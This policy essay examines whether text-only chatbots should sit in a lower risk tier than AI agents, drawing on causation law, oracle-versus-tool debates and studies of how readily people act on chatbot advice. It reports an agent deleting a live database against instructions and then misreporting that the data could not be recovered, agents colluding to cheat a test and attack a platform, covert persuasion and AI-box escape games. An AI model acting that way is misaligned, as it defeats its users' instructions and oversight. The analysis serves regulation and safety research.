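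Inducement is also an exception, and it covers much of what chatbots do. Hart and Honoré accept that a fully voluntary act may leave the causal chain intact if someone else supplied the reason for it by bribing, advising or persuading the person who acted. The supplier in *Kennedy* provided an opportunity, whereas a chatbot that recommends a drug and a dose also provides a reason. *Causation in the Law* suggests that the law makes people bear more of the risk when they give reasons than when they merely provide opportunities. Providing an opportunity can count too if people are known to exploit it, such as by leaving a car unlocked in an area with many thefts.

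Reliance on authority similarly weakens the principle. A patient who takes the dose a doctor orders chooses to swallow the pills but hardly chooses the dose. A user who cannot assess a chatbot's answer depends on it in much the same way, even though the chatbot has no medical licence.

These exceptions are hard to apply to AI companies because courts developed them for people, who have intentions. A chatbot that invents a fact may mislead a user without anyone at the company intending or knowing it, so a court could reasonably refuse to call that user the company's innocent agent. Still, if the exemption assumes an informed reader, it would be odd to apply it when the system itself has misinformed that reader.

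The philosopher Joel Feinberg doubted that voluntariness was the right test at all. As *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) explains, Feinberg held that the more expectable a person's reaction is, the less likely it is to break the chain, whether or not the reaction is voluntary. It also matters how strong a push the person needed. The article applies this to *Wallace*, a case in which a woman threw acid over a former partner, who lived in constant pain until doctors in Belgium, at his request, ended his life. His decision was considered and medically supervised, but the article attributes his death to the attacker, because only extreme suffering could have driven a man who had fought so hard to live to make that choice. (The jury convicted the attacker of causing grievous bodily harm but not of murder.)

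On Feinberg's approach, the share of people who follow a chatbot's advice directly affects its provider's responsibility. If nine users in ten will predictably follow it, the provider can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that each was free to refuse. The exemption looks much more reasonable if almost nobody would follow the advice and one unusual user does.

Even if Hart and Honoré are right and Feinberg is wrong, the principle supports the exemption less than it seems to, because it concerns whom to hold responsible after harm has occurred. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, who championed the principle, conceded that it was not a scientific theory and that one can obviously study human behaviour as the effect of causes. A regulator who sets risk tiers is deciding which precautions to require before anyone gets hurt, and so needs to know how often harm will follow. Pharmacists and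 explosives dealers need licences even though their customers are the ones who swallow the pills and light the fuses. Likewise, the supplier in *Kennedy* did not commit manslaughter, but supplying heroin was a crime whether or not anyone died.

### What agents do before anyone looks

Another argument for the exemption is that agents fail faster and on a larger scale. Mitchell and colleagues describe how the same weakness in a model has larger effects as the system gains autonomy. An inaccuracy may cause a system that calls one tool to choose the wrong one, while in a multi-step agent, later steps build on the first mistake, so errors compound.

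Even a fairly inattentive person can prevent many failures by carrying out the steps that a model recommends. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, with errors independent of one another. The chance of a run with no errors is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of unattended runs will contain an error. If a person carries out the steps on the model's advice and catches half of the errors, the error rate per step falls to 1%, and only about 18% of runs contain an uncaught mistake. The person nearly halves the failure rate, and may also notice a problem and stop before the remaining steps make it worse.

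An accident in July 2025 shows how requiring a person to carry out an AI system's suggestions might prevent harm. The investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit and had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. If a chatbot had suggested the same command, Lemkin would have had to paste it into a terminal connected to the live database. Lemkin might still have done so, but would have had the chance to ask why the app needed it.

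Agents can also act in numbers that no group of human readers could match. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents helped one another cheat on a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research (summarised in Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Human oversight is hard to staff in smaller deployments too, and IMDA concedes that continuous oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. A chatbot's output, by contrast, can take effect only as fast as people can read it and act on it.

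This is a good argument for treating an agent more strictly than a chatbot when both run the same model and do the same job, but a much weaker one for putting every agent in a higher risk tier than every chatbot. An agent that renames photos in a single folder can do little damage however fast it works, while a chatbot that answers questions about insulin doses can do a lot of damage even at the speed a person reads.

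Chatbots also operate at high volume. Suppose that one receives ten million health questions a day, that one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, and that a tenth of the people who get such an answer act on it. Then 100 people a day would act on dangerously wrong answers from a chatbot with no tools. These numbers are invented, and the true ones will vary enormously by subject and model. The mistakes would also be connected, because a flaw in a widely used model can produce the same wrong answer everywhere, whereas a bad doctor misleads only the patients of one clinic. Each reader sees only one conversation, so they can't notice the pattern.

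Mitchell and colleagues also see risk in text-only systems. They classify some risks as inherent, meaning that these come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy, including the simple processor that only prints its output. Inaccuracy is one such risk, which autonomy amplifies but does not create. Deliberate misuse may not need autonomy at all. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate human misuse from the danger of an autonomous system with bad objectives, and note that misuse can cause severe harm through systems with little autonomy. Requiring a person to act on the output is no safeguard in such cases, because that person intends the harm.

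### Safeguards built for actions

The strongest argument for the exemption is that some engineering safeguards for agents are useless for text-only systems. After the Lemkin incident, Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones so that an agent's experiments could not reach real data. This sensible safeguard would do nothing for a program with no database access. Requiring the provider of a text-only system to buy sandboxes and write permission policies would cost money without protecting anyone.

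IMDA groups the controls most relevant to agents into access controls, human approvals and guardrails, which check behaviour before, during or after an action, alongside logging and monitoring. The table covers these controls and the sandboxing, identifiers and shutdown mechanisms introduced earlier, and shows what each could do for a chatbot.

| Control | What it does for an agent | Counterpart for a text-only system |
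|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Keeps the programs it runs away from real systems | None on the provider's side, though a reader can test suggested code in a sandbox |
| Limited permissions | Restrict its tools, files and accounts | Partial: the provider can restrict which questions the system answers, and for whom |
| Approval steps | Make it wait for a person before a major action | Partial: the reader already decides whether to act, and an expert could review sensitive answers first |
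| Agent identity | Lets outsiders trace an action to an agent and its owner | Partial: a notice can tell readers that a machine wrote the text, but they can copy the text without the notice |
| Action logs | Record what it did | Partial: the provider can record conversations but not what readers do afterwards |
| Monitoring | Flags dangerous behaviour, ideally in time to stop it | Close: software can check questions and answers before the reader sees a reply |
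| Shutdown | Stops it partway through a task | Partial: the provider can end a conversation or withdraw the service but cannot recall advice |

Sandboxing is the only one of these controls with no counterpart on the provider's side, and monitoring carries over to text-only systems almost unchanged. The rest carry over in part, nearly always because the provider can't see what users do with the output. For example, an agent's log can show that it deleted a database table at 14:02, but a chatbot's log can show only that it recommended the deletion, not whether the user went through with it, on which machine or with what result.

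The defenders are right about which controls to require, but the risk tier is a separate question. On that question, the gaps in the table, if anything, count against exempting text-only systems. An operator can halt an agent after its third step and restore the files from a backup, but once a user has read a wrong dose from a chatbot and closed the window, the provider can do nothing more. Any protection has to come earlier, through testing before release and checks on each answer, which are the kinds of duties that a high tier imposes and a low tier does not.

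Such duties are not agent controls, so an exemption from agent controls leaves them untouched. A law that exempted text-only systems only from sandboxing and shutdown rules would be unobjectionable. The worry is about schemes with a single set of tiers, where a system exempt from the agent rules is also placed in the lowest tier.

### Speech and ordinary conversation

People use chatbots for everyday tasks such as translating menus and rewriting letters. A rule that puts a system in a high tier because readers might act on its words could cover all of these uses, and it has no obvious limit, since readers also act on cookbooks, search results and chemistry textbooks. Compliance costs would fall most heavily on small providers. In countries with strong protection for speech, a government that made companies prove text was safe before publishing it would also face constitutional objections.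 Tiering by action avoids this problem because officials can regulate money transfers or file deletions without judging what anyone may write.

American law can protect a publisher even when readers are badly hurt by following its book. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. They sued the publisher, but in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) a federal appeals court ruled against them, because product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book and a publisher has no general duty to check that its authors are right. A defender of the exemption could fairly ask why a chatbot company should face more regulation for producing the same text.

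Part of the answer is in the same ruling. Other courts had allowed product liability claims over faulty aeronautical charts, and the judges in *Winter* distinguished those charts from the mushroom book by comparing a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use for a mechanical purpose. They suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be a product too. Some chatbot output, such as an essay about a novel, is close to a book. A dosage or a shell command is close to a chart, because the user wants to apply it rather than weigh it. Unlike Putnam's, a chatbot company also has no separate author to point to. Courts have only begun to consider how far speech protections extend to chatbots.

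Besides, the objection is strongest against bans and licences, and most duties in a high tier are neither. Testing a medical chatbot, documenting its known errors and telling users about them does not make any of its output illegal. A scheme can also spare harmless uses without distinguishing text from action, since an agent that books a restaurant table is as harmless as a chatbot that translates the menu. The EU takes roughly this approach by sorting systems by intended purpose. The worry about ordinary conversation is therefore a good reason to keep most chatbots in a low tier, but not all of them.

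### The older debate over oracles and tools

Long before regulators took up the issue, a small group of researchers asked whether a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything, would be safe if it only answered questions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a machine an oracle, which is in effect a text-only system built on a superhuman model. He contrasts it with a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign, which pursues broad goals without waiting for commands.

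Bostrom saw advantages in the oracle design. The operators can restrict the oracle to a narrow output channel. They can ask for answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a mathematical proof, and they can put the same question to several oracles and compare the answers. He also pointed out that an oracle would give enormous power to whoever controls it, and that nothing in the design would prevent that person from using its answers foolishly or for evil ends.

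Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had already examined the safeguards in detail in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Among other safeguards, they suggested resetting the oracle between questions so that it would be harder for it to pursue a plan across conversations. They concluded that an oracle might well be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous, in large part because it talks to people. They discussed role-playing games in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and another person played the gatekeeper who could release it. Using only text, Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release the AI in three of five games. Five games with volunteers and secret transcripts are weak evidence, and they can't be used to estimate how often this would happen, but they do count against the assumption that a person who intends to refuse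 will keep refusing.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that this whole discussion started in the wrong place. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Karnofsky objected that it took for granted a machine with goals of its own, which people then had to confine. Most software has no such goals. Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, and the driver can take it or not. Karnofsky proposed to build advanced AI in the same way, and set out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short procedures:

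1. Both work out which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data.
2. The tool then presents that action to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, whereas the agent carries it out.

This may be the clearest statement of the case for exempting text-only systems. Both procedures use the same calculation, and all the added danger seems to come from the last step.

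Yudkowsky replied that the last step of the tool's procedure is much harder than it looks. A driver knows what matters about a route and can easily see if it crosses a lake. A plan for curing a disease or restructuring an economy might have thousands of consequences, and a useful summary must identify the few the user would object to. A system that chooses badly could make a disastrous plan look safe, and the user would approve it. The user's review becomes less reliable as plans get more complicated, which is also when people most want help. A small business owner who asks a chatbot for a tax strategy already has a version of this problem, even though today's chatbots are not superintelligent.

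In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen objected instead that tool AIs will not stay tools, even if they are safer. One reason is commercial. Having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its system act will outcompete a firm that waits for approval. The other reason is that agency makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose what to look up, which calculation to run and when to stop will learn faster and give better answers than one limited to what its user supplies. A company that wants only a good question-answering machine therefore still has a reason to let it search and run calculations on its own.

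Ten years later, this looks like a good prediction. Many chat applications now search the web or run code before they reply. Text-only systems are becoming the cheaper and weaker option, so an exemption for them may cover a shrinking share of the market.

If, as Gwern argues, the market pushes developers towards agency, a supporter of the exemption could argue that lighter rules for text-only systems would counter that pressure, and some companies might leave out tools their products don't really need. This argument is better than most of those above because it only requires text-only systems to be safer than agents. It is uncertain how many companies would respond, because for many products the tools are worth far more than the savings on compliance. The incentive also doesn't require a low risk tier, since developers of agents have to pay for sandboxes, approval steps and action logs in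 any case, and developers of text-only systems already avoid those costs.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues present the most developed recent proposal for a machine that doesn't act, which they call Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts track uncertainty, so when several theories fit the data, the answer should reflect that instead of relying too confidently on one. Researchers could use the system to speed up science and to supervise agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and the action would be blocked if the estimate were too high.

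The Scientist AI proposal does not readily support exempting chatbots, because Bengio and colleagues require much more of a non-agentic system than the absence of tools. They trace agency to a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. Removing a chatbot's tools reduces only the last of these, and only partly, since the chatbot can still influence its users. Developers train ordinary chatbots to imitate human writing and then to produce answers that people rate highly, and Bengio and colleagues think a system can pick up goals from both kinds of training. Scientist AI, by contrast, is supposed to explain the world without trying to please anyone. An auditor can confirm that a chatbot has no tools by reading its scaffold, but this would not show whether the underlying model has goals.

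People could misuse even a perfectly honest Scientist AI, because a true answer about how to make a pathogen more transmissible is more dangerous than a false one. It would also not be a text-only system when supervising an agent. Software would use the probability it outputs to block or permit the agent's action with no person in between, which makes it a router in Mitchell and colleagues' terms.

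## Do people do what a chatbot tells them?

The case for exempting text-only systems depends on readers stopping a good share of the bad outputs. Whether they do depends partly on uptake, the share of a system's outputs that a person or software carries out. Uptake is 100% if a scaffold runs every command an agent issues, but for a chatbot it could be anywhere from near zero to almost 100%. It also matters which outputs people carry out. Readers who ignored nine suggestions in ten at random would prevent 90% of the harm but also lose 90% of the benefit. Readers would be an excellent safeguard if they rejected only the dangerous suggestions, but if they followed those too, they would do little more than delay the harm.

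### Advice people say they followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 people who broadly represented the UK's adult population. Each participant picked health, careers or relationships and answered questions about it. Eight groups then discussed a personal problem for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models, while a control group talked to the same model about a hobby. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

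The control figure makes the headline result harder to interpret. The hobby chatbot wasn't instructed to give advice, but it still offered about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, and most people who talked to it said they had followed some. Perhaps chatbots give advice whatever the topic, and people follow it. Or perhaps many participants tell researchers they followed advice, either to be agreeable or because they can't separate the chatbot's suggestion from what they already planned to do. For example, a keen runner who hears that Saturday would be a good day for a run would probably have run that day anyway.

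Neither the 75.6% nor the 16-point difference between the groups measures what the advice caused. The 75.6% includes people who would have done the same thing without a chatbot. The difference compares advice about a problem with advice about a hobby, so it leaves out any effect that both share. To measure the effect, researchers would need a group with the same problems but no advice, and would have to check how many asked for the pay rise or went to bed earlier anyway.

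Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answers the researchers seemed to want. Participants also gave one yes-or-no answer about a conversation that may have contained a dozen suggestions, so the share who followed any one suggestion is probably lower than the headline figure.

Still, the figure would have to be far too high for uptake to be negligible. Even if two thirds of the participants who reported following advice did not do so, or would have done the same anyway, uptake would be about 25%. The earlier example of a chatbot that answers ten million health questions a day assumed that 10% of the people who got a dangerously wrong answer would act on it. At 25%, 250 people a day would act on such answers instead of 100, provided that people follow dangerous advice as readily as ordinary advice.

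The trial doesn't show whether people would reject bad advice from a chatbot, because nobody in it had the chance to. A second model screened every reply, and GPT-4o had to rewrite anything that looked harmful before the participant saw it. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages by hand and judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice, which would have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants without the screening. That low rate is reassuring about GPT-4o's advice on everyday problems.

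The researchers checked whether people were less likely to follow advice when more was at risk. They used GPT-4o to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it would be to follow the main piece of advice in each conversation. These stakes made no clear difference, and people reported following even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. The severity of the person's problem mattered somewhat. Participants with moderately severe problems were the most likely to say they had followed the advice, and those with the most severe problems were the least likely, at 62%.

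A much steeper drop would have better supported the exemption. But the estimate for stakes is slightly negative, so the trial may have missed a small effect. Most participants raised fairly minor issues, and a "very severe" problem in a paid online study is probably milder than some of the problems people bring to chatbots outside one. The researchers also could not assign severe problems at random, and people with such problems may be more or less willing than others to take advice from anyone.

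Reported uptake in the trial rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the chatbot had participants' personal details, such as their age and questionnaire answers. The effect was small, but commercial chatbots can remember far more about their users. People were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that they were not testing it against what they already knew. However, the researchers did not vary surprise experimentally, and surprising suggestions may have been more useful. The researchers had told all participants beforehand to treat the advice with caution.

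### Petitions and small donations

Researchers can avoid the problems of self-report by watching what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, run in September 2025 and March 2026. Each participant chatted for about seven minutes with a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4. In most conversations the model had instructions to persuade the participant to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or pig welfare, without revealing this aim. In the control group it discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling.

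To sign, participants had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click a button. The researchers counted only those who finished. The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points over the control group in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second. Because the control group shows how many people would have signed anyway, these are causal effects, which the advice trial could not provide.

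The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation behind the petition an average of 8p more, out of bonuses of 50p to £4. They also clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that raised money for it, but that result depended on just one petition, about child poverty.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their attitudes, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Getting them to plan when, where and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and a prompt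 that let the model mix all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7.

The correlations are weak evidence on their own, since they rest on 15 and eight data points and the strategies produced similar numbers of signatures. But another finding supports the same conclusion. The chatbot changed behaviour mainly among people who already supported the petition, getting them to do something they had not got round to doing. Its effect on attitudes was mainly among people who did not yet support the petition.

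This partly supports the exemption, because it suggests that it is hard for a chatbot to make people act against their convictions. But many harmful acts don't require a change of convictions. Someone who already distrusts their doctor, or already wants to confront a neighbour, may need only a plan and some encouragement. Feinberg holds that a predictable reaction does little to break the causal chain. On that view, a chatbot that supplies the plan and encouragement would share more of the responsibility for the result, because its reader needed so little prompting.

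It is unclear how far the results extend to acts that demand more than signing a petition, which takes a minute and an email address. The researchers also paid participants about £12 an hour for the conversation, and they suspect that getting people to engage at all is the main obstacle to this kind of persuasion. The effect may also depend on the subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of what people do with real money, reports that models explicitly instructed to manipulate clearly affected how participants invested a bonus, but had no statistically clear effect on their purchases of health supplements or their donations to a policy cause.

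### Against professional persuaders

A large effect would matter less for AI policy if any competent salesperson could match it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models compete with people who persuade for a living or for sport. For the donation experiment, they hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, with prizes for the best. Participants had a text conversation with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

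Compared with a control conversation about something non-political, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more. The canvassers were working in an unfamiliar medium, typing to strangers without being able to paste in prepared text, so the result does not show that an AI would raise more than they would on a doorstep. But typed conversation is the relevant medium for a text-only system.

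Other experiments in the same series measured agreement with statements about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and researched them in advance. The AI beat them. Many of the debaters then had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. It still beat them. Only when the researchers made the AI write at a debater's pace and length did its advantage disappear:

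| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before a reply | Effect on attitudes compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under a second | Same |

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed attitudes more. This complicates the argument that a chatbot is safer than an agent because its output takes effect only as fast as people can read it. Reading speed does limit how many people a chatbot can affect in a day, but the AI's speed still gave it an advantage within a conversation. A provider could reduce that advantage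 by making replies shorter and slower, a rare example of a control designed for a system that only writes. The effect would be modest, since the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as the average coached debater. The researchers tested the restriction only on attitudes, and facts were the least effective way to get signatures, so it might not reduce donations or petition signing at all.

The most worrying result for the exemption is that readers are supposed to be able to doubt what a chatbot writes, but in these conversations their doubts bore almost no relation to its errors. The researchers used software to check the chatbot's claims and asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between their answers and the share of claims that were false was 0.05. People also felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones, and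 false claims were about as strongly related to persuasion. Participants had no search engine in the chat window and little reason to check a policy claim in a paid survey, so people with more to lose may do better.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more of a new £1 bonus than the control group did. A single conversation is thus unlikely to turn someone into a lasting supporter. This is little reassurance when the act is quick and hard to undo, such as sending money or taking a pill, because the person only has to stay persuaded long enough to do it.

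### When good answers go in and bad decisions come out

In the persuasion experiments, a conversation with a chatbot made people more likely to do what it urged. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with medical questions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, they gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

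When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and were less likely to do so than the control group. The models alone identified the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, much less often than when they were given the whole scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, participants gave only part of the necessary information in their first message, and in nine of those they never supplied the rest. Even when the model did mention a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their answer.

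Bean and colleagues also came close to directly measuring how well people filter a chatbot's suggestions. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. That second percentage would have been 100% if they had picked only correct suggestions and about 34% if they had picked at random, so they were much closer to picking at random.

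An earlier calculation assumed that a person carrying out a model's twenty-step plan catches half of its errors, which cuts the share of runs with an uncaught mistake from about 33% to 18%. Participants in the medical trial reduced the share of wrong conditions only from 66.0% to 61.3%, a cut of about 7%. If a person caught only 7% of the errors in the plan, about 31% of runs would still contain one. That figure is probably pessimistic, because most people find it harder to name diseases than to follow a plan whose steps visibly succeed or fail. But most of the benefit in the earlier calculation came from assuming that the person would catch half of the errors.

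Readers also cannot tell when a model is inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. Each saw only one answer, and neither would have looked strange on its own. However, lay people can sometimes correct a model's mistakes, as a few participants did.

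Chatbot users in the trial were no worse than the control group at choosing between a GP and an ambulance, the decision most likely to affect their health. In the press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), the lead doctor on the study, Rebecca Payne, warns patients that asking a model about symptoms "can be dangerous". That may well be true, but if harm is measured against not having a chatbot, the trial found none on this decision. It also found no benefit, even though the models could produce most of the correct answers.

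The models date from 2024 and are now well behind the best, and the participants read about their symptoms instead of feeling them. A newer model may ask better questions, which would help when people describe their symptoms incompletely. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests miss this stage because they start from a case that someone has already described clearly. It is less obvious that better models will help people choose among the suggestions they receive.

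Real patients also push back, and this can make the chatbot's answer worse. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and a specialised medical model. These chatbots tell patients how urgently they need care, and they correctly recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. But when the user played the symptoms down without adding new medical information, for instance by writing that the bleeding had "basically stopped", the chatbots treated the case as less urgent and closed the conversation without further action. The user, who is supposed to check the advice, had persuaded the chatbot to abandon it. The users in these tests were simulated by software, and Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients predict real patients' behaviour poorly. The tests therefore show how the chatbots respond to such messages,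 but not how often real patients send them.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. So about 13% of all adults at least sometimes consult a chatbot when a wrong answer could keep them from seeing a provider.

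### Signs of action in real conversations

All of these experiments paid people to take part. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. They looked for cases in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over personal decisions and actions.

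Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and often acted on them by sending confrontational messages, cancelling subscriptions or ending relationships. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it, with phrases such as "It wasn't me."

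At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure for a popular chatbot, these small percentages would amount to about 48,000 cases of distorted belief and 18,000 regretted or otherwise misaligned actions every day. The researchers think the true rates are higher, because a user who acts on bad advice often has no reason to come back and report it. Unlike an agent's log, a chatbot's log doesn't record these actions, so the study could detect them only when users chose to mention them.

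The rates could also be too high. A user who writes "I sent it" may not have sent anything, and a model that classifies conversations will make mistakes. There is no control group, so nobody knows how many of these people would have sent an equally regrettable message of their own. Most importantly, the rates do not measure how often people do what a chatbot tells them. They count only actions that seem to rest on a false belief or conflict with the user's values, so they exclude someone who follows a sensible recipe or a bad investment tip without complaint. They also exclude deliberate misuse, because the researchers left out users with malicious intent.

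The study also shows how the filter fails outside a laboratory. In the conversations that carried a risk of distorted beliefs, users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and few tested the claims against reality. Most of those who formed false beliefs continued to hold them. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, the risky ones received more approval than average. A provider that relied on users to report such problems would therefore receive approval instead of complaints, and one that trained its model on their ratings might make the problem worse.

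### What the reader stops

People act on a chatbot's suggestions selectively, depending mostly on whether they want to and how much effort it takes. They have to start a conversation, keep reading and then act, so a chatbot that urges something they oppose will usually fail. This offers real protection against a system that tries to recruit unwilling people. It helps much less against unintended errors, because someone who asks how to treat a fever wants to follow the answer, and not at all against misuse, where the user has already decided what to do.

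The truth and danger of advice seem to have much less influence on whether people accept it. Participants could not tell which policy claims were false, chose among medical suggestions only slightly better than chance, and reported following high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. For ethical reasons, none of these experiments tested whether people would refuse plainly dangerous advice. Many people surely would, but bad advice is harder to refuse when it looks just like good advice.

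People often misunderstand complicated information from a chatbot. They are more likely to correctly follow "Call an ambulance" than a list of possible diagnoses with different warning signs. Misunderstanding could prevent some harm, since a user who misunderstands a recipe for a weapon may fail to make one, and trials in biology laboratories have tested how much a chatbot helps novices. But it isn't a safeguard in general, because users can misunderstand correct medical advice just as easily.

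Expert review may not be a reliable safeguard, though American medical law relies on it when it exempts software whose recommendations a professional can check. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI did better alone. Experts may still catch the worst errors, since averages like these can hide that, but a regulator should want evidence that they do before giving a system a lower risk tier because a professional will read its output.

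The protection a reader provides therefore varies too much between uses to justify lowering the assessed risk of every text-only system by the same amount. A chatbot that drafts petitions for people who oppose them needs little supervision, but one that tells worried parents whether a child's fever can wait needs much more, even though neither has any tools. Providers can measure the difference by testing a system with the kind of people who will use it, as Bean and colleagues recommend, and by recording what those people then do as well as how many answers were correct.

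## Does a person check code before running it?

A Mac owner who wants to free up disk space can paste a command from a chatbot into a terminal, or approve a coding agent's request to run the same command. Singapore's framework covers the agent but not the chatbot, even though in both cases the owner decides whether the command runs.

| | Pasting a chatbot's command | Approving an agent's command |
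|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The command, usually with an explanation, and sometimes a whole script at once | Usually the bare command, one at a time |
| What the person does | Copies it, opens a terminal, pastes it and presses Enter | Presses a key or clicks a button |
| How often | Whenever they decide to use a suggestion | Whenever the agent asks, which can be hundreds of times a day |
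| What they can stop | Everything, until they press Enter | The next command, after seeing what the last one did |
| Whether they can skip the step | No | Yes, by changing a setting |
| What else can check the command | The provider before the reply appears, and the operating system afterwards | The scaffold, which can block the command or confine it to a sandbox |

Chatbots and agents are each safer in some respects. An agent's user can stop a task halfway, whereas someone who pastes a twenty-line script from a chatbot normally runs all of it. But a chatbot's user can't automate the pasting without turning the chatbot into an agent, while an agent's user can turn off the approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions with that coding agent start with the prompts bypassed.

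### What people approve

When permission prompts are on, Claude Code users approve 97% of them. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands an agent proposes are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. Users do reject 39% of Claude's plans, but plans are written in ordinary language, which probably makes them easier to judge than commands.

To find out whether people notice a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers caught the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a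 model that sorts commands into safe and risky) decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed. Requiring both a tester and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue explains only part of why they missed so many.

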